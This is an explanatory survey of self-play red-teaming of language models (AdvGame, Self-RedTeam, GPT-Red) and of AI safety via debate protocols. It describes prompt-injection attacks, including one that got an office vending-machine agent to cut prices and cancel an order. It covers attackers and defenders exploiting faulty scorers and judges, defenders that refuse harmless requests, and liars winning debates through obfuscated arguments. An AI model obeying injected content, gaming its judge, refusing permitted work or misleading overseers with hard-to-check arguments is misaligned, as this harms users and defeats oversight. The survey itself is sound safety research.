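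In AdvGame, the choice of which model versions generate the training examples mattered more than training the attacker. Both models generate their examples from a moving average of their recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. When Paulus and colleagues used the latest versions instead, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%.

To test whether the attacker and defender were only going in circles, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers from throughout a training run with earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender. This is good evidence against a cycle on the attacker's side, since a cycle would have left late attackers less able to beat early defenders. During training, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker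 found another.

A learning attacker can still settle on a narrow class of attacks, as often happened in OpenAI's early runs with one defender. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weakness. After one run against nine fixed defenders, Wallace and colleagues tried each successful attack on the other eight defenders, and many didn't transfer.

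Liu and colleagues measured the same collapse against a fixed defender, where 86.3% of attacks used a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The researchers looked for 35 tactics, and the variety they found was equivalent to using 1.9 of them equally often against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

But a defender that keeps learning doesn't always prevent mode collapse. AdvGRPO's attacker still narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why their defender did relatively badly on DAN, which uses a different style of attack. They tried making the attacker's word choices more random, but this did little to vary its strategies. They suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently, or training it against several defenders, as OpenAI did.

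### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the GPT-Red system found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI ran the test in its own copy of the competition. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from testing its attacks on the defender. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks.

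GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. Its skill therefore carries over to at least one system outside its training.

The results for GPT-5.6 are also OpenAI's own. In the same competition scenarios, which neither model had trained on, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% against GPT-5.6. These tests left out the protections that OpenAI puts around its products, so the rate for a real attacker should be lower. However, the figure is an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. In practice, the successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios,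 so repeated attempts would help less than this.

Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the best case and just over 50% in the worst, where scoring errors may account for some of the attacks counted as successful.

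After the researchers corrected one grading mistake, GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack that people wrote for the competition. But these attacks were old, and the people who wrote them could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks, but it had also produced the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. A new attacker, human or model, that could study GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks would be a better test than either.

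The comparison between releases also can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, since GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement). The experiment with fixed and learning attackers is better evidence that self-play itself helps, although it used a smaller defender.

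A separate OpenAI safety document says human experts and external testers looked for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards. That testing covered cybersecurity and biology, so it doesn't check the prompt-injection figures.

### When the defender refuses everything

The simplest way for a defender to avoid harmful replies is to refuse every request. With the rewards in Self-RedTeam's table, refusing everything earns the maximum of 2 per request if all the requests are harmful. If half are harmless, it earns an average of 1, while a defender that refuses only the harmful ones still earns 2. All three open systems therefore mix in harmless requests. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker also makes some of these look harmful, so the defender can't safely refuse everything that looks suspicious.

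Another defence method, which Liu and colleagues used for comparison, almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also cut the share of harmless questions the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Judged on attack success alone, this model would look better than almost any other, so helpfulness needs a separate test.

Mixing harmless requests into training doesn't fully stop the defender from refusing them. After AdvGame training, Llama answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are written in the style of attacks, down from 98.8%. On XSTest, which contains plainly worded questions about alarming-sounding topics, its rate rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The model may have learned to treat the style of an attack as a sign of harm.

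Reasoning before replying may help a defender ignore the style of a request. When Llama played Self-RedTeam without written reasoning, it answered 52.8% of these harmless requests, compared with 93.6% when it used the full method. But the full method also included training on ordinary conversations, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Those conversations also helped the model follow instructions. On the 14B Qwen model, self-play alone lowered the win rate in AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the conversations raised it to 38.1%. The red-team reward had kept the model from refusing too often, but it didn't reward good answers more than merely safe ones.

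For agents, OpenAI uses the reward for task completion for the same purpose as the harmless requests. A defender that stops working whenever a web page looks suspicious fails the user's task and loses the reward. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it didn't start refusing legitimate requests by default, but gives no figures. The main experiments in the three open papers don't remove the harmless requests to measure their effect, so the evidence for this countermeasure is indirect.

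### When the attacker breaks the rules

An attacker can get a harmful reply without finding any weakness in the defender, for example by writing harmful content itself and asking the defender to translate it. The translation is harmful, but it gives the attacker only what it already had. GPT-Red's training rejects such requests, along with conversations that no real user would plausibly have. In agent tasks, it also rejects attacks that are too long or don't fit the format of the tool response they replace.

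Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a related failure in multi-turn conversations, where the attacker often answered the harmful request instead of trying to get the defender to answer it. Their program sets the score for the attacker's prompt to zero when it finds signs of this, such as numbered lists and code blocks.

An attacker that rewrites requests can change their meaning. If it earns a reward when the defender refuses a harmless request, it can turn the request into a harmful one that the defender is right to refuse. Self-RedTeam gives the attacker a bonus for keeping the original intent, but the reward for winning can outweigh that bonus. When Liu and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewrites kept the intent by the end of training. AdvGame uses a stricter rule, under which a rewrite that changes the meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

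Paulus and colleagues also changed the attacker's goal so that it couldn't win by making the defender write gibberish. In a zero-sum version of their game, the attacker would win this way because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. In AdvGame, the attacker has to get real help with a harmful request or make the defender refuse a harmless one.

These filters seem sensible, but the researchers give little direct evidence of how well they work. Wallace and colleagues say they inspected examples and found GPT-Red's checks highly effective, but they don't report an error rate. The checks also help score the attacker, so it has an incentive to find their mistakes.

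### When a player exploits the scorer

Even a simple checking program can make mistakes that an attacker learns to exploit. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the defender had to avoid emojis and other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted ordinary Chinese text as a violation, even though the defender hadn't broken the rule as its author meant it. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often use such edge cases. One of their benchmarks for GPT-5.6 consists of attacks that exploit unusual formatting and ambiguous rules or rewards, so a higher score may partly reflect learning to avoid faulty checks.

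The defender can also exploit the judge that scores it. Bullwinkel and colleagues worried that the defender might reply in another language to confuse the judge, so they set its reward to zero if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request were non-Latin. The defender could still find other ways to exploit the judge.

A judge that compares two replies may be harder to exploit than one that scores a single reply. When Paulus and colleagues switched their judge to single-reply scores, the rewards on their validation data looked better, but the defender did worse on outside tests. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, up from 8.5%. This is consistent with reward hacking, although the two reward curves came from different kinds of judgement and can't be compared directly. Paulus and colleagues add that a better reward model might reduce the problem without pairwise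 comparisons.

To test for judge hacking, Liu and colleagues trained a defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, but still evaluated it with WildGuard on the tests that called for it. This defender did slightly better than one trained with WildGuard on eight of 11 safety measures. The gains also held when other judges scored new attacks that adapted to the defender.

The second row of the results table shows a check by another team, Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge. They confirmed large improvements for Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but found none on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had reported a drop from 39.0% to 22.2%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the original judge, though some of it may.

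If the scorer always misses a kind of harm, the game doesn't train either model to correct it. An attacker that elicits such a reply gets no reward and learns to try other attacks, while the defender gets full reward for the reply. More training against the same scorer can't help, so someone outside the game has to notice the harm.

### When one side gets too strong

Both models need to win some of the time. An attacker that always fails or a defender that always gives in has no successes for GRPO to reinforce, just like a solver that fails every attempt at a problem. Debate training can also become one-sided, and word limits are one way to rebalance it.

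Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because turning away weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first. The attacker's rewards are high when joint training begins, then fall as the defender learns.

The attacker needs this training even if nothing stops it from writing harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed succeeded against GPT-4.1 on only 14.1% of the goals in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The 7B Qwen attacker kept its safety training, and its success rate rose from 15.8% to 72.5% after it learned to attack. A 9B reasoning model started at 0% because it often identified the task as harmful and held back, but it reached 79.1% when the reward also covered its reasoning.

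Training the attacker first may make the defender more robust, but the benefit is uncertain. Over three runs, an average of 21.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against defenders that had faced a pre-trained attacker, compared with 32.1% against defenders that had not, though the second figure had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. On HarmBench, the averages were 4.9% and 7.1%, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points.

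A larger attacker may also produce a more robust defender, but it can make the defender refuse more harmless requests. With a 14B attacker instead of a 7B one, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

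## Why should the honest side win a debate between players of unlimited ability?

An attacker in a red-team game gains nothing by finding a harm that the scorer overlooks, because it can't point the harm out. In a debate, the players speak to the scorer, so each can explain what is wrong with the other's answer.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. One round goes like this:

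1. Two copies of a model receive the same question.
2. Each copy states an answer, and both may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human reads the debate and picks the player who gave the most useful true information.
5. Training makes each copy more likely to win this zero-sum game.

After training, a developer can use the answer from step 2 without running the debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human's verdicts and judge most of the debates.

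"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first player objects that the passport needed for Bali won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement, so the debate should end only when a player has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

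The players follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of replies and counter-replies. If both players always choose their best reply, the branch they follow has the same result as the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves in Go can still count the score at the end of the game.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend

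The proposal rests on the assumption that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make each new statement fit facts that the opponent can also see, and each statement gives the opponent something else to attack.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. The players can say anything, but each can show the judge one pixel, which is always genuine. Suppose the honest player says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually the liar has no plausible reply left, and the honest player reveals the pixel that decides the dispute.

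The researchers played this game only informally. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), reports that the honest player tended to win, although the researchers usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. People may also be worse than a trained model at inventing detailed lies.

If the assumption holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both players will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They say experiments must establish whether it holds in any particular setting. It could fail when a lie matches what the judge already believes, because the refutation may depend on a premise that both players accept but the judge doesn't.

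### Finding the false entry in a sum

For some questions, the rules can guarantee that a lie loses to a good critic. Suppose eight receipts show 14, 9, 22, 7, 31, 5, 18 and 12, which add up to 118. The answerer counts the seventh receipt as 28 and claims a total of 128. The judge can add two numbers and look at one receipt. The rules require the answerer to split each disputed total into two parts, and the critic then chooses which part to dispute.

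| Challenge | Disputed claim | Answerer's split | Part the critic disputes | Receipts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipts 1–8 total 128 | 52 + 76 | 76 | 4 |
| 2 | Receipts 5–8 total 76 | 36 + 40 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | Receipts 7–8 total 40 | 28 + 12 | 28 | 1 |

The judge looks at receipt 7, sees 18, and declares the critic the winner. The answerer could have put the error elsewhere, for example by claiming 62 for the first four receipts and 66 for the rest. But the two parts must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, at least one part is false. An honest answerer can always give correct parts, so whichever parts the critic disputes, the receipt the judge checks at the end will match the answerer's claim.

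Each challenge halves the number of receipts in dispute. With 1,024 receipts, the judge does ten additions and checks one receipt. With about a billion, the judge does 30 additions and still checks only one. The critic still has to work out all the true totals itself to know which part is false. A critic that guessed would find one false entry among 1,024 only once in 1,024 debates.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For a large n, no computer could test every number in that range, but the players can keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

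### What an opponent adds in theory

Complexity theory classifies questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with n, the length of the question. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program, H, which reads the question and the debate and accepts or rejects. The players can do unlimited computation. Without players, the judge can answer the questions in the class P, those that a polynomial-time program can solve.

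A single player with no opponent extends this to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. For example, is there a route through 100 cities shorter than 5,000 km? Finding one may take an enormous search, but the judge only has to add up the distances on the route the player presents. If no such route exists, nothing the player presents will pass.

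Proving that a route is the shortest possible is harder for one player, because nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no other route is shorter. With an opponent, the judge doesn't need such a proof, because the opponent can present a shorter route if one exists.

Each further statement lets the debate settle questions with another layer of claim and reply. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means the first player can find a statement x, and ∀y means the condition holds whatever the second player replies.

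| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class | Similar training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Learning from labelled examples |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning with one player |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two moves |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | Games with many moves |

PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate with a suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer.

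The honest side should win because the method from the receipts also works on very long computations. Take a program with 100 bits of memory, counting everything it keeps track of. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and it would loop forever if it repeated one, so if it finishes, it does so within about 10³⁰ steps. The answerer claims that the program ends with "yes" and gives its state at the halfway point. The critic says which half contains an error, the answerer gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 100 challenges, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

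The idea of all-powerful players convincing a polynomial-time judge is older than the proposal to train AI by debate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace it to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

A single player can also reach PSPACE if the judge can question it interactively, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box, which gives verdicts but can't be analysed. They model human judgement as a black box and show that competition between two players still makes efficient checking possible.

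### What the argument takes for granted

The theorem describes an ideal game, and a real debate could differ from it in several ways.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The players have unlimited ability | The honest player can't find the flaw or the best reply |
| Both players play optimally | Training stops short of optimal play, or goes round in circles |
| The judge is right about the final small question | The liar steers the debate to a question that the judge gets wrong |
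| The judge can trust the evidence at the end | Nobody can show the judge the fact in dispute, such as the result of a hidden coin toss |
| One refuted step loses the debate | A human judge forgives the false step because the rest sounded convincing |
| Each step has one correct result | In a simulation with random events, the liar picks a series of lucky results that each look plausible |
| One player's gain is the other's loss | If both could win, they might agree on the same lie |

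A judge who is nearly always right may not be good enough. Suppose the judge reads 1,023 of 1,024 receipts correctly but always misreads one 18 as 28. An answerer that knows this can list that receipt as 28. It lists every other receipt correctly, so the critic can only lead the judge to the one the judge misreads, and the answerer wins every time.

People may also struggle with the final question because they don't know the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The players could narrow the debate to one inference that the judge can follow without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues aren't sure that people can follow such inferences reliably, or that they could follow a long debate even if they understood each step.

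Self-play might not produce optimal play either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a player that starts lying again. OpenAI's announcement says debate is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds that the players need to explore enough strategies during training and might not do so.

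Unlimited ability is the assumption furthest from practice. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the 2018 framework assumes that the honest player can simulate an exponential number of steps. If the honest player is limited, a liar can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that takes too much work to find.

### A judge that sees only six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six of an image's non-black pixels. They trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and then kept it fixed.

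Both players saw the whole image. The researchers assigned one to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The players named their digits and then took turns revealing one pixel, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. A search program chose each move by testing 10,000 continuations against the judge. The researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of those games.

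They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge picked the correct one.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar doesn't commit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in both versions, but much more when the liar had to commit to a digit, because the honest player could then look for pixels that ruled out one digit instead of nine. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second.

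When the dishonest player won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The judge could mistake a 5 for an 8, for instance, or a 4 for a 9. This may be because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player couldn't show the judge a black gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment shows that honesty was usually the better strategy against this judge, but not that training would lead a model to discover it. The researchers used the correct labels to assign the honest role, and neither player learned anything. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) cites a later demonstration by Kovařík that did use debate to train an image classifier. The MNIST players also couldn't make false statements about the evidence, since every pixel was genuine. The judge had learned from labelled images of the same kind.

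Random pixels are also a weak comparison. A better one would be a single player that names a digit and chooses all the pixels to support it. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from exposing lies. An opponent might help simply by choosing half of the pixels, which makes it harder for the other player to put together an unusual combination that the judge misreads.

### How much of the debate must the judge read?

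In the game with the receipts, the judge has to follow every challenge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much a judge could skip. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question's input and the debate transcript together, to decide correctly whenever the honest side plays optimally. The transcript can be much longer than that.

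The main tool is cross-examination, in which one player writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single mistake. For example, to add up 1,024 receipts, the answerer writes a running total after each one. If the final total is wrong, at least one line contains an error, and the critic gives that line's number. The judge checks whether the total on that line equals the previous total plus that line's receipt. Identifying one of 1,024 lines takes only ten bits, and the judge can ignore the others.

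Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to the judge's own reasoning. They represent the judge's program as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. After an ordinary debate, the players add three steps:

1. The answerer writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. The critic gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether they match.

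For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits. The main theorem follows from this method and a proof of the converse:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

Here f is a yes-or-no function of an n-bit input, DQC(f) is its debate query complexity, and O(log n) means at most a constant multiple of log n. The "/poly" means the judge may use a hint of polynomial length that depends only on n. With this hint, efficient debate can settle exactly the questions for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits.

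The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge that reads k bits has fewer than 2ᵏ places it could ever look. If the answer depends on all n input bits, those places must include every one of them, so k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit, and the number their method guarantees can be higher. For a judge's circuit with a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 queries, still a tiny part of a transcript that contains the value of every gate.

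All but three of the bits in cross-examination give the address of the disputed step, so a human judge would go to one place in a very long document and check one small inference, rather than consider 20 or 43 arguments. This would save a great deal of time, but the whole verdict would depend on that check, and a person might need more context to understand the step.

The method also requires a circuit that everyone knows, but nobody can write out a person's judgement as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model or another system that the players can't inspect, and how to count questions about human values. They also assume players with unlimited computing power, and don't know whether a logarithmic number of bits would still be enough if that power were limited.

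## Can the honest side still win when the flaw is too costly to find?

A critic with unlimited computing power can find the false step in any flawed argument, but a real model can't, so a liar may win with an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this happened when people debated physics problems in front of human judges.

The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debate problems were hard for them. Dishonest debaters also had several simpler tricks, which Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning helped. Under the new rules, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that word.

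The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments in which only a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they had been studying.

### One false claim among a thousand

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a liar says it is prime and supports this with two claims: it has no factor below some number X, and it has no factor above X. The liar chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to narrow the range until only a factor was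 left, and RSA encryption relies on factoring being too hard.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. It then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false. It is the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. With suitable new statements, the liar can split each claim again so that a true claim gives two true parts and a false claim gives one true part and one false part. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

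Faced with an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can only reply that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long honest argument. If the judge checks one claim, that claim will be true in the honest argument and almost always true in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the fast test, so the critic's failure to find a flaw is strong evidence for the proof but weak evidence that there are no factors. They saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about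 a final claim was that one was nearly 100% confident and the other 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is false. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. For instance, an expert may be right to be 90% confident because of long experience, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

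### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the problem by having the answerer write out every step of its work. Where the task calls for human judgement, the answerer writes a prediction of what a person would say. As in cross-examination, the critic then points to one step and the judge checks only that step.

If the task takes T steps, the honest player needs computing time proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than the task itself. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest player has unlimited computing power.

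An honest critic can find a false step by checking an argument line by line. A liar would need more than 10³⁰⁰ lines to argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out each possible factor.

A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At one step, the answerer leaves out a study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the answerer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the critic doesn't dispute a step, a random draw with the stated probability decides its result. Both players contribute to the random number, so a dishonest player can't choose favourable results.

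This version works only if small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the result. If every probability is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must be off by no more than Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements is constant for a fixed K, but it grows with K² and can be large. With the figures in the published protocol, K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs often use much larger numbers than a practical system would need, and a computer-checked version of this proof uses different figures.

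The main drawback is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For example, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate avoided this length by following only one branch of the argument, but that also made obfuscation possible.

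### Putting a probability on each claim

Prover-estimator debate goes back to following one branch, but the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The answerer is called the prover, and the critic, called the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the current protocol in the July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*:

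1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol checks whether these new probabilities fit the estimator's earlier one, and pays the prover if they differ in the direction it predicted.
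5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim directly, and the protocol compares the estimator's last probability with that verdict.

With k rounds still to go, the prover's reward is

(1/ρ)ᵏ · a · (v − p).

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim. The prover sets a to 1 to signal that p is too low, −1 that it is too high and 0 that it is about right. The value v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. In the last round, v is the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, the protocol uses the estimator's new probabilities to sample which sub-claims are true and which are false, then works out v from them. The estimator receives the negative of each reward. The constant ρ measures how sensitive an argument may be to errors, and the stakes grow by a factor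 of ρ each round.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start, on average (1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹ times the probability that the estimator gives to the prover's answer.

Suppose the prover defends the false claim F with the 1,024 claims above. The estimator correctly gives F a probability of 0, so the prover gets no starting reward. The estimator then estimates that exactly one of the first two sub-claims is false, with equal chances for each. This is consistent with its estimate for F, so the prover gains nothing. After ten rounds, the estimator gives the last claim a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If the prover challenges this estimate as too low, it usually gains 1/1,024, but once in 1,024 debates it loses 1,023/1,024. Its average gain is zero because it can't locate the flaw either.

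An honest prover can still beat a dishonest estimator. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator is wrong about the main claim by 0.8. To keep its next probabilities consistent with that error, it has to be wrong about at least one sub-claim by 0.2 or more. The prover picks the sub-claim with the largest error. The error can shrink by a factor of four each round, but the stakes grow by the same factor. When the estimator is finally checked against a person's verdict, the prover gains at least four times what it lost at the start. If the estimator switches to correct probabilities earlier, its probabilities become inconsistent, and the prover gains at that point.

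This argument depends on a condition called ρ-stability, which requires that if each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε. Without this condition, the estimator could be completely wrong about the main claim while only slightly wrong about each sub-claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least (1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹ on average. For a prover that is right on a share s of questions, some estimator can keep its average payoff to at most

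s(1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Wrong answers therefore lower the payoff. But with ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, perfect honesty is worth only 1/256, so training would have to detect a small difference.

The estimator's computation also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only for small splits. To show that a good enough estimator exists, the proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever the prover can tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could train an estimator this way, because each correction requires the true answers.

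### What the July 2026 version corrected

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described an earlier version in which each probability could depend on the preceding sub-claims being true. The original main theorem contained an error because its definition of stability used these conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's marginal probability, which is its overall chance of being true.

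A claim's marginal and conditional probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims that must all be true, and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each claim has a 10% marginal probability of being false. But if the first nine are true, the conditional probability that the tenth is false is 100%. Under a definition that limits errors in conditional probabilities, this would be a large error. Under the corrected definition, errors of 10% have made the conclusion certainly false, so ρ must be at least 10.

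The protocol also changed so that the estimator gives probabilities for whole combinations of sub-claims, and the players continue with the marginal probability of the sub-claim the prover picks.

The new version still offers weaker guarantees than doubly-efficient debate. Its theorem about correct answers applies only at a Stackelberg equilibrium and doesn't guarantee the result of any particular debate. An honest prover whose only argument is unstable can lose even if both players know the answer. The protocol has no way to separate true unstable arguments from false ones, so it has to reject both.

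### Checking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The answerer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the answerer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the answerer must defend it in the same way. After d rounds, a person judges the claim they have reached.

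The main example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the answerer says that 66 are sound and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that standard, so the answerer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that doesn't know which papers are bad can pick one of the 66 at random and find a false sub-claim with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

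If the answerer says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper can change the result. Checking one of the 50 at random might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

The critic measures this difference with fractional block sensitivity. It gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and looks for the smallest possible total,

ρ = min Σ tᵢ,

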